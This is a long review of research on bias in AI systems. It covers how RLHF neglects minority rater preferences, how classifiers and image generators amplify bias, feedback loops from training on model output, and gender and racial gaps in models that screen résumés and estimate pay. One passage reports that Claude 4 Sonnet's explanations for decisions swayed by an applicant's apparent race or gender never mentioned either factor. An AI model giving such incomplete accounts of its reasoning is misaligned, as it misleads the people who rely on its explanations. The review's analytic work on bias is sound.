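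### Training for the worst-off group

A model could reproduce the raters' proportions and still give most low-income students the wrong answer about grants. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead ask how well each group fares. They define a group's "alignment gap" as the difference in reward, by that group's own standards, between a model tuned only for the group and the shared model. For a sufficiently distinctive group, they prove that

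gap ≥ C × ε × (1 − η) / β²

Here η is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and C collects technical constants. They call this an impossibility result because more data cannot close the gap while everyone shares one reward model. Group size has a fairly modest effect on this lower limit. If a group's share fell from half to a tenth and nothing else changed, the limit would rise by a factor of 1.8.

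The first experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. In the simulated feedback, 80% of the raters preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. After ordinary RLHF, the model's reviews were very positive but didn't reflect the minority's preference for brevity. Short, positive reviews would have satisfied both groups, because the majority didn't care about length.

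In a larger experiment, the researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. They trained a single reward model and tested how often it predicted each group's choices.

| Majority raters per minority rater | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

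By the time the minority made up a third of the raters, most of the damage had occurred, and the reward model predicted the minority's choices slightly less accurately than random guessing would.

The remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts raters into groups without knowing who they are. It fits several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, refits the models and repeats. It then tunes the language model to maximise

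min over groups u of (average reward for group u) − β × KL(π, π₀)

In each round, the program finds the group with the lowest average reward and improves the model for that group. Group DRO applies the same principle to errors.

In a smaller experiment, MaxMin-RLHF produced film reviews that were both positive and short. In a larger one, its answers beat those of the untuned model 57.5% of the time by the majority group's standards and 60% by the minority's. A single-reward model trained with a ten-to-one majority beat the untuned model 55.1% and 45.1% of the time, respectively. MaxMin-RLHF therefore raised the minority's win rate by about 15 points without lowering the majority's.

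That result is promising but narrow. It is based on only 50 test prompts, and GPT-4 both supplied the simulated preferences and judged the answers. When the researchers tested whether the program could sort raters correctly, they used two groups of equal size, which is easier than finding a small minority. The rule also cannot distinguish a neglected group from an objectionable one. If the least satisfied raters wanted more jokes about disabled people, training would concentrate on pleasing them.

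### Simulated tastes and real groups

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, and collected 971 comparisons. As in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, none of the minorities was a social group. A single reward model predicted 46.9% of the choices correctly. Sorting the comparisons into three clusters and fitting a reward model to each raised this to 67.9%. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

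Gopinadh and colleagues call one group the majority and the other two minorities, but each had 20 raters. Their results show that averaging incompatible tastes produces a poor reward model, but they can't show how a group's small size affects it. The researchers also tested only simple reward models and did not tune a language model.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians of varied ethnic backgrounds to judge AI answers to questions on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged each of the three answers to a question, and they could accept as many as they liked. On 85 of the 107 questions (79%), at least two answers won majority approval. A system that kept only the most popular answer would discard the others. One of the paper's examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent,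 or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence of cultural disagreement than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice between two answers would hide. On 44 questions, answers tied for most accepted, so the tie-breaking rule decided the winner. The study reports no results by ethnic group, and it compares ways of counting approval without training a reward model.

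*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the opinions that reward models favour with those of real demographic groups. The models matched several groups poorly and sometimes gave higher rewards to harmful stereotypes. Instructing a reward model to favour a particular group's preferences did not fully correct this. These findings make the simulated results more relevant because they show similar problems affecting real groups, but they don't establish how much of the problem comes from averaging and how much from prejudiced raters or biased text.

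Developers could recruit raters who better represent the population, and *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) examines whether representative feedback changes a model's behaviour. Better recruitment would matter a great deal if the current raters held unusual views, but it would not by itself protect a small group. If a perfectly representative panel split 90/10 between two answers, ordinary tuning with β set to 0.1 would still favour the majority's answer by about 3.5 billion to one.

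### A separate reward for each user

Another approach is to tailor answers to each user. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that if 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, a model should learn which kind each user wants. Developers could add a small set of parameters for each user, train a reward model with a personal component, or include the user's preferences in the prompt. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text, but the paper has no experiments of its own.

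Researchers have developed many such methods. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists some that learn a group's preferences, some that build a reward model for each person, and some that ask users what they want. In the Pell Grant example, a personalised chatbot could tell low-income students about the grant without mentioning it to everyone else.

The chatbot would first have to find out who has a low income. Some models already guess traits like this from the way people write. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reviews research in which models inferred users' race, gender, age, income or disability and then gave stereotyped answers. A user who mentions a wheelchair might receive unrequested advice based on what the model associates with disabled people.

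Personalisation can also cater to a user's prejudices. A reward model trained on the choices of someone who thinks women make poor leaders would learn to reward answers that express this view. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found a milder form of this in models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some answers openly based an evaluation on the user's stated preference. Others never mentioned the preference but described what the user liked warmly and what the user disliked disparagingly. The published examples include rival schools of philosophy, where the harm is slight, but the same bias would be more serious if the user disliked an ethnic group.

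Gârbacea accepts that personalisation could trap people in their existing views or help a system manipulate them, and proposes limits. Tone, length and technical level could vary freely. Sensitive or value-laden subjects would need safeguards, while factual accuracy and protection from harm to other people would stay the same for everyone. These limits would prevent a model from inventing facts about women to please a sexist user, but it is less clear whether they would prevent an accurate answer that mentions only the failures of female politicians.

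*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that a single average reward is inadequate but argues that some standards should be non-negotiable, and accepts that this would exclude a vast range of preferences people hold. Someone would have to decide what those standards are and express them in a form that training can use.

### Written principles and current practice

Companies already use written principles alongside human ratings. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers according to a list of principles, and its choices can replace those of human raters. A principle can include information that a comparison leaves out, such as the fact that some students depend on financial aid. A developer could therefore instruct the model to mention aid even if most users find that tedious.

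Written principles can also come from the public. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped produce the principles through deliberation. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on standard benchmarks such as mathematics. This is encouraging for minority groups, although the majority can still outvote them when the public decides which principles to adopt.

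AI feedback does not remove the exaggeration that Slocum and colleagues describe. Their formula depends on how often one answer wins, whether the choices come from a thousand people or from one model asked a thousand times. If an AI judge preferred one answer 80% of the time, tuning at the same setting would again produce odds of about a million to one. The judge may also have learned stereotypes from its training text. Replacing raters with principles therefore changes whose judgement the model learns, and makes it more important that the principles are good.

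Anthropic and OpenAI both combine human ratings with other sources, such as a written constitution or model-generated data. The split among human raters is therefore only one influence on how a current chatbot handles a disputed question, and the formula for two answers isn't enough to predict the result.

Remedies designed for minority preferences have had less influence on products. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that developers have not yet applied methods based on voting theory or plural values to widely available models. It also criticises pairwise comparisons because they don't show why a rater preferred an answer, or whether the choice reflected personal taste or a view of what would be good for everyone. A rater who skips past the Pell Grant might still want the chatbot to mention it to a student who needs it, but can't express that by choosing between two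 answers.

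## Do models exaggerate the biases in their data?

Preference training can turn an 80/20 split among raters into a nearly unanimous answer, but models can also exaggerate a majority without preference training. *Bias amplification* occurs when a model links a group to a trait more strongly than its training data do. If the cook is a woman in 70% of the training pictures of cooking, and the model labels the cook as a woman in 85% of similar new pictures, it has amplified the link by 15 percentage points.

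Models can exaggerate the biases in their data when they have to give a single best guess, but they don't always do so. Some well-known estimates of this effect shrink when researchers choose a fairer comparison, and some models show less bias than their data.

### How 70% becomes 100%

Suppose that the cook is a woman in 70% of cooking pictures, and that a model must name the cook's sex in pictures that show only hands and a pan. The model makes the fewest errors by always answering "woman", which is wrong 30% of the time. Answering "woman" for a random 70% of these pictures would match the data but be wrong 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). Training for accuracy alone therefore pushes the model to answer "woman" for all of these pictures, which exaggerates the 70% in the data.

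When a picture clearly shows who is cooking, the model can label the cook's gender without guessing. If half the pictures were clear and half gave no clue to the cook's gender, the model would label 85% of the cooks as women.

A language model can keep the 70/30 split during training, but the exaggeration can come later, when a program picks each word from the model's probabilities. Most such programs have a setting called temperature, written τ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If "she" has a probability of 70% and "he" 30%, the new probability of "she" is

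0.7^(1/τ) / (0.7^(1/τ) + 0.3^(1/τ))

| Temperature | "she" | "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% |
| 0 (always take the likeliest word) | 100% | 0% |

These figures describe one choice between two words. In a story, a character's gender may depend on a name, and a lower temperature favours the most likely name, whichever gender it suggests. For *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) generated more than three million texts about 220 occupations with versions of OLMo, a model with public training data. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 made little difference to the gender balance of the base model's texts, though sampling settings like this did affect the tuned versions.

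### The first measurements

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, first measured amplification in models that label photographs. For each activity, they compared the share of women among the people in the training pictures with the share of women in the model's labels for new pictures. Women made up 67% of the people cooking in the training data and 84% in the model's labels. The model would produce about the same increase if half the cooking pictures gave no clue to the person's gender and it guessed "woman" for all of those, although the study did not test this explanation.

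The amplification averaged 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities, and 3.6 points in a second collection, which paired people with 66 kinds of object. Activities that already leaned heavily towards one gender tended to shift further. For example, men made up 88% of the people tuning something in the training data and all of them in the model's labels. But the results varied a good deal, and fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

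Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, showed that this measure mixes two kinds of error. A person's gender can influence which object or activity the model recognises, or the object can influence which gender it assigns. Men were 70% of the people pictured with keyboards, but 83% in the model's labels. The model labelled too many of the people beside keyboards as men, even though it detected keyboards in pictures of men less often than it should have. A developer would therefore need to fix the gender labels, or stop predicting gender if the product doesn't need it.

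The older measure could also get the direction of a bias wrong. Men made up 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so the measure linked ovens to men. But men were about 71% of all the people in the collection, so ovens were more common in pictures of women. When the model strengthened the link between ovens and women, the measure recorded a fall in bias.

Wang and Russakovsky removed most of the measured amplification with a simple adjustment. The model had labelled 75.6% of people as men, when 71.2% were. They changed the cut-off for labelling someone a man until the two percentages matched, and average amplification fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. Zhao and colleagues had proposed a more complicated remedy, which adjusts the model's labels until each activity's gender ratio is close to the one in the training data. On the same test, it reduced amplification only to 2.1 points.

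Another experiment supports the guessing explanation. When Wang and Russakovsky masked the people in the pictures, the amplification from assigning gender by context rose from 2.7 to 4.9 points. The model relied more on the surroundings when it could see less of the person.

A model that predicts its labels perfectly does not amplify their bias, because its answers have the same proportions as the labels. Zero amplification is a modest goal, since a hiring model that exactly copied its raters' harshness towards women would achieve it.

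### Do the prompts match the captions?

The evidence of amplification seemed even stronger for image generators. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared pictures made by Stable Diffusion with its training pictures for 62 occupations. Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures whose captions mentioned an engineer, but in only 10% of the pictures generated from prompts that asked for an engineer without specifying a gender.

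However, many captions state the person's gender, especially when that gender is less common in the job. Gender words appeared in 68% of captions for female mechanics and 30% of those for male mechanics. Among engineer captions without gender words, only 10% of the pictures showed women. The model produced the same share, so it reproduced the imbalance in those captions rather than exaggerating it.

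Seshadri and colleagues then made the comparison progressively fairer.

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.6 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.7 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.8 points |
| Captions meeting both conditions | 4.4 points |
| The same captions, reused as prompts | 0.7 points |

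The last figure probably understates the model's amplification, since many of those captions specify which gender to draw. For reused captions without gender words, amplification was 2.1 points. That is still much less than 12.6, so most of the apparent amplification came from how the comparison was made.

This changes the explanation for the bias more than it changes the harm. Someone who types "engineer" still gets nine men for every woman. The cause is partly that people write as if men were the default, much as white Americans seldom mention their own race. A developer could rewrite training captions to state gender more consistently, which is a different fix from changing how the model learns.

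### When does amplification occur?

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, trained models to sort pictures into two classes. They created two artificial groups by inverting some of the pictures, like photographic negatives, and leaving the rest normal. This let them control the bias exactly by choosing how strongly inversion was linked to the correct class.

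The models consistently exaggerated partial links in the data, but had nothing to amplify when there was no link. Amplification was strongest early in training, when the models relied on inversion because it was easier to detect than a picture's content, and declined as they learned to recognise the content. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model had to detect inversion and the content defined the group, the model's bias early in training was weaker than the bias in the data.

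They then blended two pictures, one showing the group and the other the class, and varied which was more visible. The models amplified bias mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. This could matter for real photographs, where a person's apparent gender is often easier to see than their job. A model trained to tell doctors from nurses may use gender as a shortcut, particularly if it is small or its developers stop training early.

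Bias amplification also depended on the amount of training data and the size of the model. Beyond a certain point, more data reduced amplification. Models with very little capacity or a lot of it amplified bias more than medium ones. The most accurate setting did not produce the least amplification, so developers may have to trade one for the other. These results come from two-class image tasks with invented groups and may not apply to language models.

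Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, add a mathematical account, but they use "amplification" in a different sense. They ask whether sharing one model widens the gap in error between two groups:

amplification = (gap with one shared model) / (gap with a separate model for each group)

A value above 1 means that sharing widens the gap. This is a performance failure, and it can happen without the model expressing any stereotype.

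Formulas derived for simplified linear models predict each group's error from the number of examples, the number of parameters and the noise in the labels. They show that the ratio can exceed 1 even when both groups are the same size and the data contain no misleading correlations. Balancing a dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that a shared model will have the same error for both groups. In one set of experiments, longer training widened the gap for models with more parameters than examples and usually narrowed it for smaller models.

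Training one model on both groups can also help the group with worse data. Subramonian and colleagues trained an image classifier on red and green digits, with 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green digits mislabeled. The gap in error between the colors was smaller with a shared model than with separate ones, because what the model learned from the cleaner red examples also applied to the green digits.

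### Training on a model's own output

A bias can grow over several generations if people post a model's output online and developers use it to train the next model. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) simulated this with the photographs that Zhao and colleagues had used. They chose activities in which 60% to 80% of the people were women, 70% on average. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women. In each later round, they added 5,000 pictures and trained a new model on the enlarged collection. After 16 rounds, the share labelled as women had risen to 97% when models had labelled 80% of the added pictures, and to 95% when they had labelled half. In activities that leaned towards men, the models increasingly labelled people as men.

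Most of the exaggeration was present before the loop began. The first model added 20 points, and the next 16 rounds added at most seven.

Human-made data can keep such a loop stable. Suppose each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model, and each new model exaggerates its training data by δ. If the models eventually settle at an excess of x over the human data, the mixed training data will have an excess of x × k/(m + k), because only that share comes from models. The next model adds δ, so

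x = x × k/(m + k) + δ, which gives x = δ × (m + k)/m

Taori and Hashimoto prove that this is an upper limit, provided that δ does not grow as the dataset does. If models label half the new data, the total excess is at most twice δ. If they label 80%, it is at most five times δ, and if they label all of it, there is no limit.

The limit is useful only when δ is small. For the gendered activities, δ was about 20 points, so even the lower limit was 40 points above a starting figure of 70%. That is 110%, which rules out nothing. In another test, half the pictures in a collection showed dogs, and the first model reproduced that share closely. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures labelled as dogs had risen by less than one point.

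The way a model chooses its answers affects how much it exaggerates the biases in its data. Sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities roughly preserves the mix in the data, but always choosing the most likely answer does not. Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly trained GPT-2 to complete sentences and counted the quotation marks in its output, a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with a method that searches for the most likely sentence.

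### Does AI-written text make later models more biased?

The concern has become more practical as AI-written text spreads online and developers deliberately use models to generate training data. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that generated data over-represent the most common patterns, so a model trained on them can inherit an exaggerated version of the biases of the model that produced them. An early experiment in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) found that a model's output became less diverse when it trained on its own text. Fresh data slowed the decline but did not stop it.

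In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested gender bias by training a small language model on 27,752 professional biographies. They had it write new endings for the biographies, trained it on the results and repeated this for five rounds. Their main measure, the gap between how often the model correctly recognised men's and women's professions, rose from 13.2 to 19.4. It had already reached 15.8 after one round, when the model's score on a general knowledge test had barely changed, so bias could grow before a developer noticed other damage.

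Their other results are less consistent. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap rose to 18.8, then fell to 13.5. Proskurina and colleagues also stress that the models became better at predicting text as the bias grew. But they measured this on each round's own training data, so the improvement may only mean that the generated biographies were becoming more predictable. By the fifth round, the general knowledge score had dropped from 42% to 32%.

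Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found that training each generation of a model on text from the last usually did not amplify the traits they had given it. ("Idempotent" means that repeating a step changes nothing further.) The traits included flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. In 270 trials with generated documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12. Traits grew reliably only when the researchers kept applying preference training to the same model and always treated its newest answers as the better ones. This growth mostly disappeared when they restarted from the original model each time.

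The two studies do not directly conflict. Roe and colleagues did not test social stereotypes, and they counted a trait as amplified only if it rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, a threshold that could miss gradual drift. Proskurina and colleagues used one small model and one kind of text. Together, the studies suggest that training on AI-written text can amplify a bias, but that the outcome depends heavily on the method. Keeping human data in the training set is a sensible precaution, and *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) cites several studies in which doing so reduced the general damage from such loops.

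### Models with less bias than their data

Some models reproduce a harmful pattern less often than it appears in their data. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiment with GPT-2, an automatic classifier rated 23% of the original text as toxic, but only 14.5% of the first model's output.

Later training can also counteract a bias in the training data. Thaler and colleagues found that only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones in OLMo's training data. Women were slightly rarer still in the base model's answers. Some of that difference may come from the mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues identified, since the prompts were neutral and the training sentences were not. Tuning the model to follow instructions made women more common in its answers, although the stereotyped pattern across jobs remained.

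In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked OLMo 3 to write about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the workers' gender. Except in the most male-dominated jobs, the share of women among the model's characters was higher than in American employment figures. Each stage of tuning increased this tendency, and by the last stage the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those in the base model. If the base model made half the workers in a job women, the final model would make about 76% of them women.

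The data for the first tuning stage do not explain the change. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appeared more often with men. Gadhia and colleagues chose some of these jobs because the base model already tended to assign them to women, which may enlarge the overall skew. But the base model overstated women's share in nearly all of the 84 occupations they checked. Its stereotypes about which jobs suit women and which suit men remained after tuning.

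## What sexist patterns have been measured in language models?

Like OLMo 3, other language models show mixed biases. Researchers can easily find sexist associations in them, yet many recent models, when used as recruiters, slightly favour women over equally qualified men. Some also suggest lower pay for the women.

### Associations learned from ordinary text

In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test. They based it on the Implicit Association Test, a psychology test that uses people's reaction times to reveal biases. The newer test compares the numbers in word embeddings instead of reaction times.

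The test takes two lists of target words, such as men's and women's names, and two lists of attribute words, such as career and family words. Each name w gets a score:

s(w) = (average similarity to the career words) − (average similarity to the family words)

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose men's names have an average similarity of 0.30 to career words and 0.20 to family words, while women's names average 0.22 and 0.28. Subtracting the family average from the career average gives 0.10 for men's names and −0.06 for women's names, a gap of 0.16. Researchers test whether chance could explain the gap by shuffling the names between the two lists. There are 12,870 ways to split sixteen names into two lists of eight, and if very few of them give a gap as large as the real one,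 chance is an unlikely explanation.

Caliskan and colleagues used embeddings trained on 840 billion words, according to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019). *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that words such as "brother" and "grandfather" were closer to science words than their female counterparts. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) reports that embeddings trained on large public text collections consistently reproduced the biases that a psychological test finds in people.

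Text is clearly the main cause here, because these embeddings learn from which words appear near each other, without annotators or preference training. The score is harder to interpret as evidence about the writers, because it mixes explicit and implicit bias, as *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) points out. A sentence saying that women belong at home and a neutral sentence about a mother cooking dinner could both move words for women closer to family words.

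UN Women made similar claims about modern chatbots in July 2026. Open Magazine's *AI Isn't Neutral* (2026) reports UN Women's finding that about 20% of models' completions of openings such as "A woman is..." were sexist or misogynistic. The article doesn't name the models, so the figure is weak evidence about any current system.

### Younger and less experienced

Caliskan and colleagues concluded that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases", as quoted in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019). An accurate imprint of what people write can still misrepresent the world. Age is useful for checking this because census data include it.

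American census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. Yet Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women look younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, and that nine language models also associate women with younger ages than men. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the more strongly a job or social role was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with old age (correlation of 0.87).

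The researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, half with women's names and half with men's. They matched the names for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience.

ChatGPT also scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to score higher, and age helped men more than women. Older men scored highest, although young women scored higher than young men. These effects are statistically strong but small. Each extra year of age added about 0.04 points, so the 1.6-year age gap would lower women's scores by less than a tenth of a point. Over 30 years, age would raise men's scores by about 1.2 points more than women's.

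GPT-2 had no preference training, so web text alone can produce the link between women and youth. The résumé results fit the same explanation but don't prove it, because OpenAI had also tuned GPT-4o mini on human feedback. Guilbeault and colleagues don't identify a definite cause, but they suggest that the heavily male makeup of Reddit's users and Wikipedia's editors may play a part. Researchers could test this by training a model on text from a more gender-balanced group of writers.

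### Female characters in animal stories

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to continue a very short story about a talking bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit. The prompt did not indicate the animal's gender. The models wrote 23,800 continuations of up to three sentences, set at a river, in a kitchen, in a store or on a farm. In an earlier survey, 1,327 people continued a nearly identical story set at a river.

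| Who wrote the stories | "He" | "She" | "It", "they" or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% |
| Models, river | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% |
| Models, all four settings | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% |

In the paper's headline comparison, models were six times less likely than people to write a female character. In the river stories alone, which are a fairer test, people did so nearly five times as often as the models. Newer models were not necessarily better. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made 65.2% of its animals male and 1.8% female, while the older GPT-4o made 40.2% male and 2.8% female.

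Finkley and colleagues speculate that developers encourage neutral language to counteract gender bias, and that this reduces the number of female characters. Neutral language can't be the whole explanation, because replacing "he" and "she" at the same rate would have left the balance between them unchanged. Instead, "she" fell from 25% of the gendered characters in people's river stories to 8% in the models'. Part of the reason may be that the models used neutral language especially often for cats and birds, which were among the few common animals that were more often female in a survey of 300 popular children's books, according to the University of Washington (2026).

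The study doesn't establish which stage of training is responsible, because it tested no base models. English speakers often call animals "it", so the models may have learned this from the training text rather than from later training by developers. The books suggest that the training text also favours male animals. Sampling settings are an unlikely cause, since changing the temperature made little difference.

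The results also show that an improvement in one area may not carry over to another. OLMo 3 overstated the share of women in most of the occupations that Gadhia and colleagues tested, but it made only 3.2% of the animals in its stories female. Finkley and colleagues had expected this kind of difference, because developers have probably paid more attention to stories about doctors and flight attendants than to stories about bears.

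### Identical résumés with different names

Critics see findings like these as parts of one problem. *How AI Fails Women* (Gender Equity Policy Institute, 2026) argues that AI systems learn from the records of an unequal world, reproduce its stereotypes, make the results look objective and pass them on to later systems. In one of its examples, GPT-4 ranked possible diagnoses for a patient whose breathlessness came from a blood clot in the lung, and it put panic or anxiety disorder higher if the patient was a woman.

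Hiring is a good test of this argument because researchers can change an applicant's name and keep the rest of the résumé the same. Economists developed this method to study human employers. In one experiment with over 83,000 applications, employers' contact rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for applicants with distinctively Black names, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name*.

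In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to 14 models, using about 6,000 real American job advertisements. Each pair of applicants had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. A second test varied gender and held race constant.

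GPT-3.5, the only 2023 model tested, favoured men over women by 1.9 percentage points. It also favoured white applicants over Black applicants by 2.1 points, inviting only the white applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. It made the same decision for both applicants in the other 94% of pairs.

Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points, and none significantly favoured white applicants. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, and none significantly favoured men. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap on either test.

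Combining results for everyone of one race can hide important differences between men and women. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100, with names, skills and work histories assigned at random. The table compares each group's scores with those of white men with similar résumés.

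| Applicants | Difference in average score | Difference in chance of scoring 80 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

Black applicants as a whole scored only 0.07 points below white applicants, because Black women's higher scores largely offset Black men's lower ones. GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five, so an average difference of only 0.3 points on a 100-point scale could mean that 6% of applicants lost five points each and the rest lost nothing. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would qualify, and 14 fewer Black men per 1,000 applicants would get an interview than similar white men.

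The team later tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and again found an advantage for women and a disadvantage for Black men, according to VoxDev's *AI in hiring*. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, also found that some systems discriminated especially against Black men. The models they tested, which retrieve résumés by comparing embeddings, favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases, according to Keita and colleagues, so the advantage for women does not extend to every kind of screening model.

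The gaps in these audits may not be due to race or gender alone, because a name can also suggest a person's income, education or citizenship. The researchers also tested general-purpose models with short instructions, not the products employers buy. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of screening software, must face claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

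### Why would a model favour women?

Safety training is the most common explanation. Gao and colleagues suggest that it first pushed models past neutrality into favouring women and Black applicants, and that better methods are now moving them back towards neutrality. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found slight preferences for women and non-white candidates. Gaebler and colleagues also suspect the later stages of training, but say the cause is unclear.

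The release dates fit this account but are not strong evidence for it. Gao and colleagues compared different models, not one model before and after safety training, and their starting point is a single model. An and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 favoured women makes that starting point less certain. One team asked for a score and the other for a yes or no, and that difference alone may have reversed the result. The OLMo 3 study did compare stages of one model and found that tuning produced more female characters, but it tested stories, not hiring decisions.

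Racial and gender gaps in how models treat job applicants depend on the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate, and the gaps almost disappeared in simple tests. When they added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants.

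Meta's description of its culture included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour minorities. When Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases, gaps of a similar size remained. These prompts included an instruction not to discriminate, which could have contributed to the gaps. It can't be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues didn't give that instruction and still found gaps in the same direction, though usually smaller ones.

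Karvonen and Marks also changed the models' internal calculations. They found the directions along which a model's internal numbers differed between Black and white people, and between women and men, then moved every applicant's numbers to the midpoint. The gaps fell below 2.5 points. This is good evidence that the models were using race and gender in their decisions, but it doesn't show which stage of training caused this. For 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, its explanations never mentioned either.

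Results also vary by model. Gao and colleagues found their largest gap in favour of Black applicants in a small version of Meta's Llama, and no significant gap in a larger, slightly newer version.

Some reported gaps may come from the test itself. *Fragile preferences* reports that GPT-4o-mini, when choosing between a man and a woman, picked the woman 54.8% of the time but picked whoever was in its preferred position in the list 92.8% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Switching between rating and ranking affected the results about as much as the names did. A small gap from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a general preference for either sex.

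### Hired more often, offered less

A model can favour women in hiring but men in pay. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on 120 real résumés. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they usually rated women as more qualified. Yet all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women lower pay on average. The pay gap was under three cents on the dollar across all industries, and 11 cents in the worst case. Telling the models to be fair, or to explain their reasoning, did not reliably help.

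Keita and colleagues found a similar pay gap in five mostly older models. They made matching male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Each model estimated salaries in two roles, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role.

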